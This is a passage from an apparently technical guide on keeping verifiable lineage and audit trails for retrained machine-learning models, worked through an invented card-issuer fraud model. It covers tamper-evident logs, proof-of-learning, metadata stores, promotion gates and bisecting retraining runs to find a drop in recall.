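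Atlas relies on the log's operator being honest. That suits a company that distrusts only its cloud provider, but the card issuer may also have to suspect its own log administrators, in which case the issuer would still need outside witnesses. Atlas's limited GPU support is also a problem, because run 397 used eight GPUs. A complete system would have to include the protected modes that newer GPUs offer.

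Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. This exclusion has mattered more since October 2025, when academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted Intel's signing keys and used them to forge the hardware's signed statements. The attack needs physical access, which a data-centre employee may have.

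### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) is one attempt to prove, without trusting the machine, that a particular training computation took place. As proof, the trainer keeps the training data, copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, and a list of the examples used between one copy and the next. A verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with that next copy. Checking a few intervals takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

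GPUs can round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept a small distance between its weights and the saved ones. The paper argued that faking a proof would take at least as much work as honest training. Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described a successful fake. The attacker, who already has the final weights, trains honestly for a few steps and then adds small, computed changes to the input data so that one further step seems to lead to those weights.

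Checking the largest weight changes first would catch crude attempts to join unrelated training histories, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argues that proof-of-learning has deeper problems. A successful fake would seriously weaken an audit trail. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if the same model had a second valid history, nobody could tell which examples had really trained it.

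Repeating part of the training is still useful inside the issuer. An investigator who has the snapshot, code, seeds and parent model can rerun night 397 in full, which takes about two and a half hours. A close match with the recorded model supports the record, but an ordinary rerun can't rule out an alteration whose effect is no larger than the rounding differences.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

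A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. The trainer first publishes *commitments*, short values that fix the data and the model without disclosing them. It then proves that running the declared training procedure on that data produces that model. The verifier checks exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't need the tolerance that made proof-of-learning easy to attack.

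The difficulty with proofs of training is the computation they require. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls them substantially harder than proofs about a finished model's answers, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters.

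Proofs of fine-tuning reached much larger models in 2025, mainly by using LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For one step on one training example, proving took 122 to 249 seconds and computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds. At the slowest model's rate of about 13 minutes a step, 10,000 steps would take 93 days on one GPU.

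*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds a step for small LoRA matrices and 31.2 seconds for matrices twice that size. At the faster rate, 10,000 steps would still take 47 hours if the server proved them one after another. The system combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of about 4 MB, which a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed. They also recommend that an independent party record the commitments to the data and settings before training starts, which would stop a trainer from choosing them to suit the result.

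Many fraud-detection teams use XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) can prove that a given dataset produced an XGBoost model. It checks whether each branch of the finished trees is the best choice for the data, which avoids repeating the training. With 100 trees and a dataset of about 30,000 credit-card clients, the proof took 22 minutes on a fast local network and required exchanging 61 GB of data. The invented issuer trains on more than 2,700 times as many rows. The verifier must also take part while the trainer makes the proof, so an investigator who arrives a month later can't check it independently.

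| System | What it proves | Largest model tested | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | A complete fine-tuning run | LoRA matrices of rank 16 | 31.2 seconds a step |
| Melissaris and colleagues | A complete XGBoost training run | 100 trees of depth 5 | 19 to 53 minutes on a local network |
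| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Liang and colleagues reach their low figure by leaving the training history out of the proof. They timed the main operations separately on artificial numbers and added up the results. In their scheme, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses the test text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. Such a proof would expose a false claim about recall but could not show which data the model had learned from. The card issuer can follow the same order without the cryptography by logging the model's digest before the evaluation team chooses some of the test payments.

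Full proofs of training are worth the effort mainly when the verifier is not allowed to see the training data. The issuer's own investigators can see it, so for now they will learn more by rerunning the training.

### What the card issuer should use

| Protection | Danger it reduces | What remains | For the card issuer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write-once storage | Deletion or overwriting | False or missing records | Use it |
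| Hash chain or Merkle log with witnesses | Undetected changes and backdating | False new entries | Use a chain for runs and a tree for label changes |
| Signature by the platform | A false record from the training script | A corrupt administrator or stolen access | Use it, at SLSA level 3 |
| Trusted hardware | Interference by the machine's administrator | Physical attacks and faults in approved code | Consider it if an outside company runs the training |
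| Zero-knowledge proof | A false claim about the computation | False data behind a valid commitment | Wait for lower costs |

A small team could start with write-once storage and the morning email, which take perhaps a day to set up. None of the protections in the table would have stopped run 395, because someone changed the 3,000 labels before the pipeline hashed them. The log of label changes contains the evidence against that person, so it needs the same protection as the retraining records.

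## Storing lineage so that it can be searched, and refusing models without it

By run 412, the invented card issuer has a record of every retraining run and a far longer log of label changes. To find which models were trained on one version of the labels, an investigator could open every record in turn. The search takes only moments with a *metadata store*, a database that holds both the records and the links between them.

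### The data model of ML Metadata

ML Metadata, an open-source library from Google, has one of the clearest designs for such a store. TensorFlow's *ML Metadata*, the library's guide, describes four main kinds of entry:

- An *artifact* is something that a step reads or writes, such as a dataset or a model.
- An *execution* is one run of one step, with its settings.
- An *event* links an artifact to an execution, as an input or an output.
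- A *context* groups artifacts and executions that belong together, such as everything in one project.

Every artifact and execution has a type, and the team chooses each type's properties. In the guide's example, a dataset has a day, a split ("train") and the address of the file. The store doesn't hold the data, and the example includes no digest, so the issuer should add a property for the SHA-256 digest of each artifact.

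ML Metadata's data model has no entry for a person, but the guide suggests using contexts to track the owner of a run. The issuer could create a context for version 12 of its nightly schedule and record the employee who last edited it as a property. One query would then list every run that this version started. ML Metadata stores whatever name the calling program supplies, so it needs the same care as MLflow's user tag.

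The library can store its entries in a SQLite file or in a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. By default, however, its server uses a temporary in-memory database that keeps nothing between calls, so a team that forgets to configure the server will have no lineage to search.

### The graph for runs 396 and 397

In the issuer's store, the entries for two nights might look like this:

```
LINEAGE GRAPH, RUNS 396 AND 397 (invented example)

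context      schedule "nightly-retrain", version 12
             (contains both training runs)

execution    training run 396
  input      snapshot txn-2026-09-13
  input      labels table, version 8852
  input      code c94e1d7
  input      model 395
  output     model 396   sha256:a6c1...3f58

execution    training run 397
  input      snapshot txn-2026-09-14
  input      labels table, version 8871
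  input      code c94e1d7
  input      model 396   sha256:a6c1...3f58
  output     model 397   sha256:f35b...21ce

execution    deployment of model 397
  input      model 397   sha256:f35b...21ce
  output     copies on payment servers 1 to 12
```

Each line marked "input" or "output" is an event. Model 396 is one artifact with two events, because run 396 wrote it and run 397 read it. That artifact joins the two nights into one graph. Both runs also link directly to the same code commit, so a bug in that commit is easy to connect to both.

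### Backward and forward queries

A backward query starts from a model and finds what went into it. Suppose an investigator wants to know where the model on payment server 7 came from:

1. She hashes the file on the server and gets f35b...21ce.
2. She searches for the artifact with that digest and finds model 397.
3. She follows its output event back to training run 397.
4. She follows the run's input events to the snapshot, the labels, the code and model 396.
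5. She looks up the run's context and finds version 12 of the schedule, which employee 20417 last edited.
6. She repeats steps 3 to 5 for model 396, then for model 395, and so on.

Starting from the file is safer than starting from the name "model 397" in a registry, because someone may have replaced the file. If run *r* produced model *m* from the inputs *x₁* to *xₖ*, the full ancestry of the model is

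A(*m*) = {*x₁*, …, *xₖ*} ∪ A(*x₁*) ∪ … ∪ A(*xₖ*)

The search ends at artifacts that no recorded run produced, such as a file from a payment processor. Some services limit how many links one query can follow. Amazon's SageMaker, for example, has allowed at most ten. Each night adds two links, one from the model to the run and one from the run to the previous model, so a single query would go back only five nights.

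A forward query starts from an input and finds everything made from it. One use, according to TensorFlow's guide, is to mark models built on bad data. In the invented example, an investigator might start from version 8841 of the labels table, which contained the 3,000 altered labels. Only run 395 read that version, so a query that stops after one step returns only model 395. But each later run, up to run 412, started from the weights of the model before it, so the complete query returns 18 models, including the one now in use. Testing is needed to find out whether the false labels harmed all 18.

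The answer also depends on how finely the pipeline divides its data into artifacts. If each 2 TB nightly snapshot is one artifact, a forward query on it finds only the one run that read it, even though about 99% of its payments were also in the next night's snapshot. If each daily file is an artifact, a forward query on a file finds all of the roughly 100 runs that read it. This requires about 100 input events a night, or 36,500 a year, which any of these databases can easily hold.

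Neither query can find an input that nobody recorded. In TensorFlow's sample code, the program that trains the model also writes the `DECLARED_INPUT` event. If the issuer's preparation code reads a table of merchant categories without declaring it, the table will be missing from the graph. The platform should therefore write these events, as it does the rest of the record.

### MLflow, Kubeflow, the cloud services and OpenLineage

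Few teams build a lineage store from scratch. Many already use MLflow, or Kubeflow, an open-source platform that runs machine-learning pipelines on clusters of machines. The large cloud providers have their own lineage services. OpenLineage is an open standard for the messages that data tools send when a job starts, finishes or fails, and a separate database collects them.

| System | What it captures automatically | Editing and deletion | Does it authenticate the user? | What survives a move |
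| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLflow | Settings, scores and models, if the team turns on automatic logging | Users can overwrite tags and delete runs | Only if the team turns on login | Export tools can copy runs, but the copies get new identifiers |
| Kubeflow Pipelines | The status of each step and the artifacts that steps exchange | Programs can update entries in place | Depends on the installation | Uncertain, because the metadata database is changing |
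| Google Cloud | Artifacts and settings of runs on its pipeline service | Users can delete entries singly or in bulk | Yes, through the cloud account | Other catalogues may import only some links |
| Amazon SageMaker | Inputs and outputs of SageMaker jobs | Users can edit and delete entries | Yes, through the cloud account | Links depend on Amazon's own identifiers |
| Azure Machine Learning | Inputs, outputs and code version of submitted jobs | Users can delete some kinds of entry | Yes, through the cloud account | Tools that work with MLflow can read the runs |
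| OpenLineage | Datasets that supported tools, such as Apache Spark, read and write | Depends on the receiving database | Depends on the receiving server | The shared format and naming rules help lineage survive |

Automatic capture generally covers only what happens inside the system. Google Cloud's *Track the lineage of pipeline artifacts* explains that Google's own pipelines record a run's artifacts and parameters in the metadata store. If an engineer trains a model on a laptop, someone has to enter its lineage by hand.

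Google's store, like similar services, gives users a lot of freedom to change its records. It uses ML Metadata's concepts, with artifacts and executions as the nodes of a graph and events as its edges, according to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform ML Metadata*. Google Cloud's *Manage Vertex ML Metadata*, which still uses the service's older name, explains how to create entries by hand, delete one, or purge all that match a filter, such as those from before a certain date. The service also doesn't check whether a change of state makes sense, so a user with write access could mark a failed run as complete. This freedom is useful for tidying up after experiments, but an audit trail needs to be protected from such changes.

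In a note on a proposed change to Kubeflow's model registry, Burdo (2026) describes MLflow's file addresses as immutable, whereas Kubeflow's registry allows updates to an artifact. But a fixed address, like a version number, doesn't guarantee that the file itself is unchanged.

Authentication is less of a problem with the cloud services because they check every caller's credentials, but a shared role can still hide which person made the call.

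### Lineage that outlives its software

Teams often lose lineage when they change software. Informatica's *Google Vertex AI*, a manual for a data catalogue that imports records from Google's service, lists only one kind of lineage, from a dataset to a model version. An investigator with only the catalogue probably could not trace the code or the initiator.

Even a team that stays with one product may have to migrate its lineage records. Kubeflow's *ML Metadata*, from the documentation for release 26.03, describes a pipeline service that still depends on Google's library of that name. It also warns that upgrading to version 2.15 changes the database irreversibly, and advises teams to back up first. HumairAK (2025), in *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs*, proposes removing ML Metadata from Kubeflow Pipelines in version 3.0 and storing lineage in the platform's own database. The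 proposal was still open in June 2026, and the code to migrate old records was to come later.

According to an AI-generated review that a colleague posted under the proposal, the draft let programs change a task's record after its run had finished. If the final version keeps that flaw, a program could rewrite the history of a completed run through the normal interface.

Red Hat removed the ML Metadata server from the model registry in OpenShift AI, starting with version 2.23. The repository page for Google's *ML Metadata* library warns that releases before version 1.0 may be incompatible with earlier ones. *Proposal for AI Hub v1* (pboyd, 2026) suggests dropping experiment tracking from Kubeflow's model registry, partly because nobody is known to use the feature. Neptune, a commercial tracker, closed its hosted service in March 2026 after OpenAI agreed to buy the company, so its customers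 had to export their records.

ML Metadata's four kinds of entry are still a good design for the card issuer, but the issuer should not rely on any one product to preserve its evidence. It should also save each retraining record as an ordinary signed file and be able to rebuild the searchable store from those files.

### Why a tracker's entries are weak evidence

Spoczynski and colleagues criticize experiment trackers, including Weights & Biases, Neptune and Kubeflow Pipelines, for typically holding unauthenticated records. Even if a tracker checked the user's password when it received an entry, anyone who later reads an unsigned entry has to trust the tracker, its administrators and everyone who could have changed the database in between. Spoczynski and colleagues make a similar criticism of EQTY Lineage Explorer, which records detailed links between datasets, settings and models but lacks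 cryptographic guarantees that the artifacts are authentic.

Security flaws in MLflow and other trackers make this trust harder to justify. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported several flaws in ClearML, another open-source tracker. One was that its file server required no authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could read, change or delete its files.

An attacker who can alter entries can lead investigators to the wrong person or hide a link between a model and its data, and one who can alter model files can give the payment servers a backdoored model. Many trackers hold both entries and model files, so a single flaw might let an attacker replace a model and update its stored digest to match.

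The issuer can keep its tracker for searching and use the append-only log to check that records haven't been changed. When a run ends, the platform signs a digest of the full record and adds the signed digest to the log. The tracker holds a copy of the record and the digest's position in the log. When an investigator runs a query, a program recalculates the digest of each record the query returns and compares it with the one in the log.

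The links need this protection as much as the entries do. If someone deleted the event that connects run 395 to version 8841 of the labels, a forward query from the labels would return nothing, leaving no record to check. The issuer should therefore compare the whole store with the log every night. This comparison finds deleted records, which leave log entries with no match, and inserted records, which have no log entry. Rebuilding the events from the signed records and comparing them with those in the store reveals any missing link.

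A legitimate update can also stop an entry from matching its original digest. TensorFlow's sample code, for example, marks a run as "RUNNING" and later overwrites this with "COMPLETED". The issuer should therefore log the start and end of each run separately and let the store show the latest state.

### The promotion gate

An audit trail is of little use if the pipeline can deploy models that are missing from it. A *promotion gate* is an automatic check that admits a model to production only if its record is complete and passes verification. Tan and colleagues propose a broader gate that checks models, datasets and software packages before they enter training, fine-tuning or deployment.

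For each artifact, their gate checks the file format and requires a safe loading method, then verifies any signatures and attestations, then scans the files for malicious code. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor the artifact while it runs. The gate then allows the artifact, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine. It records every decision.

For the invented pipeline, the gate could check five things about each new model:

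1. The retraining record has every required field and a valid signature from the platform.
2. The append-only log contains the record's digest.
3. The stored snapshot matches its digest.
4. The parent model passed the gate itself.
5. The file that is about to go to the servers matches the `output_model` digest.

Run 397 finished at 05:03:48 and its model went live at 05:30, which left 26 minutes for the gate's checks. Rehashing 2 TB takes about 17 minutes on one fast core, so all five checks would fit in that time.

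| Finding | Decision | What the issuer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five checks succeed | Allow | Deploys the model |
| A field is missing, or the log is unavailable | Quarantine | Keeps the previous model running while someone investigates |
| A digest or signature is wrong | Block | Keeps the files and starts an investigation |

Keeping the previous model for another night usually does little harm, so the issuer can set the gate to refuse a model whenever the checks are inconclusive. After a refusal, the next run must start from the last model that passed, because otherwise the quarantined model's weights would reach production a day later.

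Frequent false alarms could still lead staff to approve quarantined models without checking them. If the gate wrongly quarantines one model in 100, the issuer will have three or four false alarms a year, but a company with 200 nightly pipelines would average two a night.

Run 395 would pass all five checks, so the issuer could add a rule that quarantines a model when one account has changed an unusual number of labels since the previous run. Tan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of scanning a model's files, which can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor in its weights.

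### Emergency releases

Someone will eventually ask to bypass the gate. If the current model is failing, restoring an earlier one is often the quickest fix. The earlier model has already passed the gate, so the gate only needs to check that the file still matches its digest and record the new deployment.

A new type of fraud is harder to handle because there may be no earlier model that recognises it. Suppose an engineer at the invented issuer wants to retrain on Saturday afternoon with special settings. The issuer should never waive the data snapshot, the digests or the initiator's identity, because nobody can reliably supply them later. A full evaluation of every customer group and a detailed written reason can wait until Monday.

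Two people should sign any such exception, and the log should record their names, the checks they waived and an expiry time, perhaps 48 hours later. If nobody has completed the record by then, the servers should revert to the last fully approved model. Tan and colleagues give no procedure for emergencies, but they plan to measure how often people make exceptions to the gate's policy. The issuer should count them too, because a team that declares an emergency every week is effectively working without the gate.

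### Models from outside

A model from another company usually arrives without a retraining record. Tan and colleagues work through a case in which a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files and quarantines the model. The gate's record lists the missing claims and possible fixes, such as repackaging the model in a safer format or obtaining a signature. If the team has an isolated test machine, it can load the model there. The gate would block the model if loading it started unexpected programs or opened unexpected network connections.

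In the lineage graph, an outside model is an artifact that no recorded run produced. The issuer should record the model's supplier, version, digest, arrival date and results on the issuer's own test set. Backward queries will stop at this artifact, so the contract should require the supplier to keep its own training records and show them to investigators after an incident.

Some suppliers only answer requests over the internet and never hand over the model file. The issuer can't compute a digest of such a model, and the supplier may change it without notice. The best substitute is to log the version name with each request and send the same set of test payments every day. A sudden change in the answers would suggest that the supplier has replaced the model, though random variation could hide a small change.

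### What the research says about practice

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how teams build monitoring, audit and lineage into deployed machine-learning systems. They found that researchers were moving from editable logs to lineage based on cryptographic hashes. One system they describe, HvCoSS, puts digests of the data, code, settings and weights into a Merkle structure and writes the root to a shared ledger. Another, LIFEDATA, stores versions of the data with information about who labelled them, which would help with a case like run 395.

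Several of the studies also propose gates. One lets a model advance only when the required evidence satisfies the policy, and another applies stricter checks, including human approval, to riskier models. But Nirujan and colleagues found that most of the evidence came from proposed designs and prototypes, with fewer tests in realistic production settings or over long periods. Their map of the studies shows 34 that deal with deployment but only one that deals with data labelling, which is the least-studied stage and the one where the invented attacker changed the labels.

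Another team might have selected different studies. The two reviewers who judged the full texts had low agreement (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and settled their differences by discussion.

Nirujan and colleagues cite two studies of public code as evidence of what developers do. Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source repositories and found that simple experiment trackers were much more common than tools that manage whole pipelines or check models after deployment. Foalem and colleagues examined 85 repositories that use software for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers mostly logged training scores, settings and system performance. They seldom logged fairness measures or results for separate groups.

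Neither study surveyed companies, so they can't show how many teams keep complete lineage for their deployed models. Private pipelines at banks may be better or worse than public code. Nirujan and colleagues say trackers are popular because they are immediately useful to developers, while tools that require a team to restructure its pipeline meet more resistance. A team will probably get a more complete trail if its pipeline writes the records automatically than if engineers have to fill them in.

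## Finding the run and the change that made the model worse

With a complete trail, the staff of the invented card issuer have a record for each of the 32 runs that could have lowered recall from 91.0% to 89.2%. They should investigate in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence.
2. Return to the last good model.
3. Confirm that the file on the servers matches its recorded digest.
4. Rule out faults in serving (the software that passes payments to the model and acts on its scores) and changes in the payments themselves.
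5. Find the first bad run.
6. Compare its record with the record of the run before.
7. Test each difference by retraining.

### Securing the evidence and the servers

Clean-up jobs keep deleting old files during an investigation, so the staff should suspend them and extend the locks on every snapshot, model and log since run 380. They should also copy the model file from each payment server, because rolling back to an older model will overwrite it, and they should save a sample of recent payments with the scores the servers gave them.

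The staff then put model 380 back on the servers. It was not trained on the past month's frauds, but they know how well it works. New models should stay off the servers until the staff find the cause, since a run on faulty data could bring the problem back even if it started from model 380's weights.

Next, they hash the copied files and compare the results with the `output_model` digest for run 412. If the hashes don't match, someone replaced the files or a deployment went wrong, and there might be no bad run to find.

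### Ruling out serving faults and changes in fraud

A good model can give bad answers if the software around it is faulty. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain of worse responses. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes these to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% at the peak.

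Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, and its engineers did not at first connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with the traffic change made that day. The card issuer should therefore log changes to its serving software alongside its model deployments.

A similar case followed in spring 2026, when users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three product changes made between 4 March and 16 April, none of which altered a model's weights. One was a new instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with it. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the tool's standing instructions to measure each line's effect. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop.

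To check its own servers, the card issuer can run model 412 on a separate machine over the saved payments and compare the results with the servers' scores. The staff should recalculate inputs such as the number of payments in the past 24 hours, because the servers may have computed them wrongly before passing them to the model.

If the scores match, the staff can test whether fraud itself has changed by scoring the old and new models on old and new frauds. They need payments that neither model trained on. The nightly test sets are unsuitable because a payment held out one night may be used for training the next. Suppose the issuer has always kept the payments of a small group of cards out of its training tables, and a second team has checked their labels. With 10,000 frauds from each period, the results might be:

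| Model (invented example) | Recall on frauds before run 380 | Recall on frauds since run 380 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 380 | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 412 | 89.3% | 89.2% |

If fraudsters had changed their methods, model 380 would also do worse on the newer frauds. It does about as well on them as before, so the cause is a change in the model, and the staff can start looking for the run responsible.

### Halving the range

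Programmers often search for the change that broke a program by testing a version halfway between a good one and a bad one, then repeating this in the half that must contain the fault. The same method works on archived models. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as keeping an interval (*g*, *b*], where *g* is the latest version known to be good and *b* the earliest known to be bad. Each test moves one end of the interval to the middle, and the search stops when only *b* is left.

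For 32 candidates, this takes log₂ 32 = 5 evaluations. The staff score each model on the same 10,000 recent frauds and call it bad if its recall is below 90.1%, halfway between the good and bad results.

| Evaluation | Runs still suspected | Model scored | Recall | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 381 to 412 | 396 | 91.0% | Good |
| 2 | 397 to 412 | 404 | 89.3% | Bad |
| 3 | 397 to 404 | 400 | 89.1% | Bad |
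| 4 | 397 to 400 | 398 | 89.3% | Bad |
| 5 | 397 to 398 | 397 | 89.2% | Bad |

Run 397 is the first bad run, although its record shows a recall of 90.8%. That night's test set came from the same snapshot as the training data. If the snapshot contained frauds labelled as legitimate, missing them would not have lowered the measured recall. The staff therefore score the archived models again instead of relying on the recorded recall.

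The staff could find the cause sooner by starting with the runs most likely to be at fault. Gao and colleagues studied 8,172 bug reports from three large software projects and found that half the bugs came from the newest 0.69% of changes. Using past patterns to choose which changes to test saved about 26% of the steps on average. For the card issuer, that would save one evaluation out of five, but nobody has shown that faulty retraining runs follow the same pattern.

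Scoring a fraud model on a small test set takes minutes, so the issuer could score all the archived models and plot the results. Halving is more useful when each evaluation takes a lot of work, for example when people have to read and grade a language model's answers.

### When halving fails

The method assumes that every model after the first bad one is also bad, but in a nightly pipeline later models may recover. Suppose someone incorrectly relabels payments that are 94 days old, just before run 384. Six nights later, those payments drop out of the 100-day window, so the models from run 390 onwards may improve. If an unrelated fault begins at run 397, halving will find run 397 and miss the earlier episode.

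The staff should also score model 395 separately, because its training data included the 3,000 altered labels. In the invented example it scores 91.0%, so those labels do not explain the fall, though they may have made the model worse on a group of payments too small to noticeably affect the overall score.

Halving also gives a misleading result when quality declines gradually. If recall falls by 1.8 points evenly over 32 runs, it crosses 90.1% about halfway, and the search again stops near run 397, which lowered recall no more than any other run. The staff can recognise this by comparing models 396 and 397, which differ by 1.8 points after a sudden fall but by less than 0.06 in a steady decline.

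A steady decline has no single bad run, so the staff should compare the records of runs 380 and 412, then retrain from model 380 on the snapshot for run 412. A poor result would mean that the current data are enough to cause the problem, while a good one would suggest that the fault built up in the weights over successive nightly runs.

*Time Travel* (2025) points out that halving is no longer guaranteed to find the right change if the same version can pass one test and fail the next. A single error sends the search into the wrong half for good. If each evaluation has a 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

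A more careful search gives every run a probability of having made the model worse and updates these probabilities after each test. *Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) describes a tool that does this, and one of its examples is a machine-learning pipeline whose pass rate falls from 95% to 75%. If model 396 looks good in a test that is right 90% of the time, ordinary halving rules out runs 381 to 396, but the probabilistic method gives those runs a combined probability of 10%, so later results can return the search to them. The tool still assumes a single change, so it would not solve the problem of a model that recovers.

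The apparent fault may also be due to chance. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, tested a similar method on 13,600 test failures at Google. About 40% had no culprit, meaning no change that caused the failure, because the test had failed by chance. Where there was a culprit, ordinary halving found it about 96.1% of the time and the best version of their method about 97.5%. Their method had a larger advantage in recognising failures that no change had caused. The card issuer can guard against such false alarms by scoring models 396 and 397 again on a second set of frauds before going further.

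All these methods need the old models. V8's *Flake bisect*, which documents a similar search for Google's JavaScript engine, notes that the search fails if the server no longer holds the older builds. The card issuer could retrain a missing model from its snapshot, but that takes about two and a half hours instead of a few minutes.

### Comparing the records of runs 396 and 397

A program can list the fields that differ between the two records. Leaving out the times, test sets and results, the list might look like this:

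| Field (invented example) | Run 396 | Run 397 | Does it change every night? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data snapshot | txn-2026-09-13 | txn-2026-09-14 | Yes |
| Parent model | Model 395 | Model 396 | Yes |
| Seeds | 39601 to 39603 | 39701 to 39703 | Yes |
| Container image | 7d42...e18a | 18fa...6e03 | No |
| Installed files | 3b96...50fc | d270...94bb | No |

The code, configuration and hardware are the same. The parent, model 396, scored well, so it is an unlikely cause. The remaining possible causes are the data, the container image with its installed files, and chance variation from the random seeds.

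The records can't show whether the image or the data caused the fall, because both changed that night. The image is the only unusual change, since the data change every night. *Mojo* (2026) gives one way it could matter. Upgrading cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, can change how the hardware carries out a calculation even if the training code stays the same.

### Retraining all four combinations

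The staff can find out by training models with each snapshot in each image. They start every run from model 396 and use five seeds for each of the four combinations. The 20 runs take two and a half hours each, or 50 hours in total on one machine. The runs should use an isolated copy of the pipeline so that no experimental model can reach the servers, and each run should have its own retraining record.

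Repeating each combination shows how much recall varies by chance. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ and each combination has *n* runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

σ√(2/*n*)

With σ = 0.3 points and *n* = 5, the standard error is 0.19 points. A real fall of 1.8 points is more than nine times that and would be obvious. A difference of 0.3 points is only 1.6 times the standard error and could easily be chance.

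The average recalls might be:

| Data (invented example) | Image from run 396 | Image from run 397 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snapshot from run 396 | 91.0% | 90.7% |
| Snapshot from run 397 | 89.2% | 89.1% |

Changing the snapshot lowers recall by 1.8 points in the old image and 1.6 in the new one. Changing the image lowers it by 0.3 points with the old snapshot and 0.1 with the new one. The snapshot change therefore caused nearly all of the fall, while the image has no clear effect. The staff can now look for the particular payments responsible.

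If the results had been bad only for the new snapshot in the new image, the cause would have been the combination of the two, for example a new library misreading a new kind of row. If all four averages had been close to 91.0%, run 397 might have had unlucky seeds, or its record might have been incomplete. The staff could then have repeated the run with its original seeds.

All 20 models should be evaluated on the same test set as the archived models. Using the same five seeds in every combination helps less than one might expect, because even a small change in the data can make training proceed differently.

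### How much results vary between seeds

The figure of 0.3 points is realistic for some models and far too small for others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Picard, who trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the large ImageNet dataset with 50 seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports 0.12 to 0.38 points for three versions of an image-recognition system, though with only three seeds for each.

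The amount of training data seems to matter a great deal. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 3 points across 80 ResNet-50 training runs on a very small dataset, some 30 times Picard's figure for the same kind of network. Language models can vary by a similar amount. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models as teachers, reports a standard deviation of 2.0 points across three runs.

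Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen when a team doesn't measure this variation. They were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek and saw little gain in accuracy. For several weeks they blamed their training data and built five more datasets. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain.

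Two of the three scores were nearly identical, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect an occasional failure rather than even variation between runs. A team that ran such a model only once might mistake a bad run for the effect of a new dataset. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the failure occurs.

They also give a formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

*n* ≈ 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

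Here Δ is the difference to detect. With this many runs, a team has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The card issuer would need 21 runs per combination to test whether the new image lowers performance by 0.3 points. If its models varied by 4.4 points, as the Greek models did, it would need about 126 runs per combination to detect even the fall of 1.8 points. The issuer should therefore measure its own σ, ideally before anything goes wrong.

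### Why identical inputs can give different weights

Repeating run 397 with its original seeds may not reproduce its weights exactly, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding can make the result depend on the order. In 32-bit floating point, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because 100,000,001 is rounded to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

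The order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first, and the GPU's software may choose different methods for the same operation depending on available memory. Each difference is tiny, but training can magnify it over many steps. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing a single bit in a model's starting weights led to a very different final model.

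PyTorch has a setting that forces it to use repeatable methods, but these can be slower. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) leaves the setting off for that reason and warns readers not to expect to reproduce its results exactly. *Verde* (2025) describes a library that fixes the order of operations so that different kinds of hardware give the same answer.

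The card issuer doesn't need to repeat a run exactly for its investigation. A different digest for the repeated run's weights is not evidence of tampering, and the staff should compare the recall of several runs instead. Exact repetition would be useful in a dispute, because a matching digest would be strong evidence that the recorded inputs produced the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

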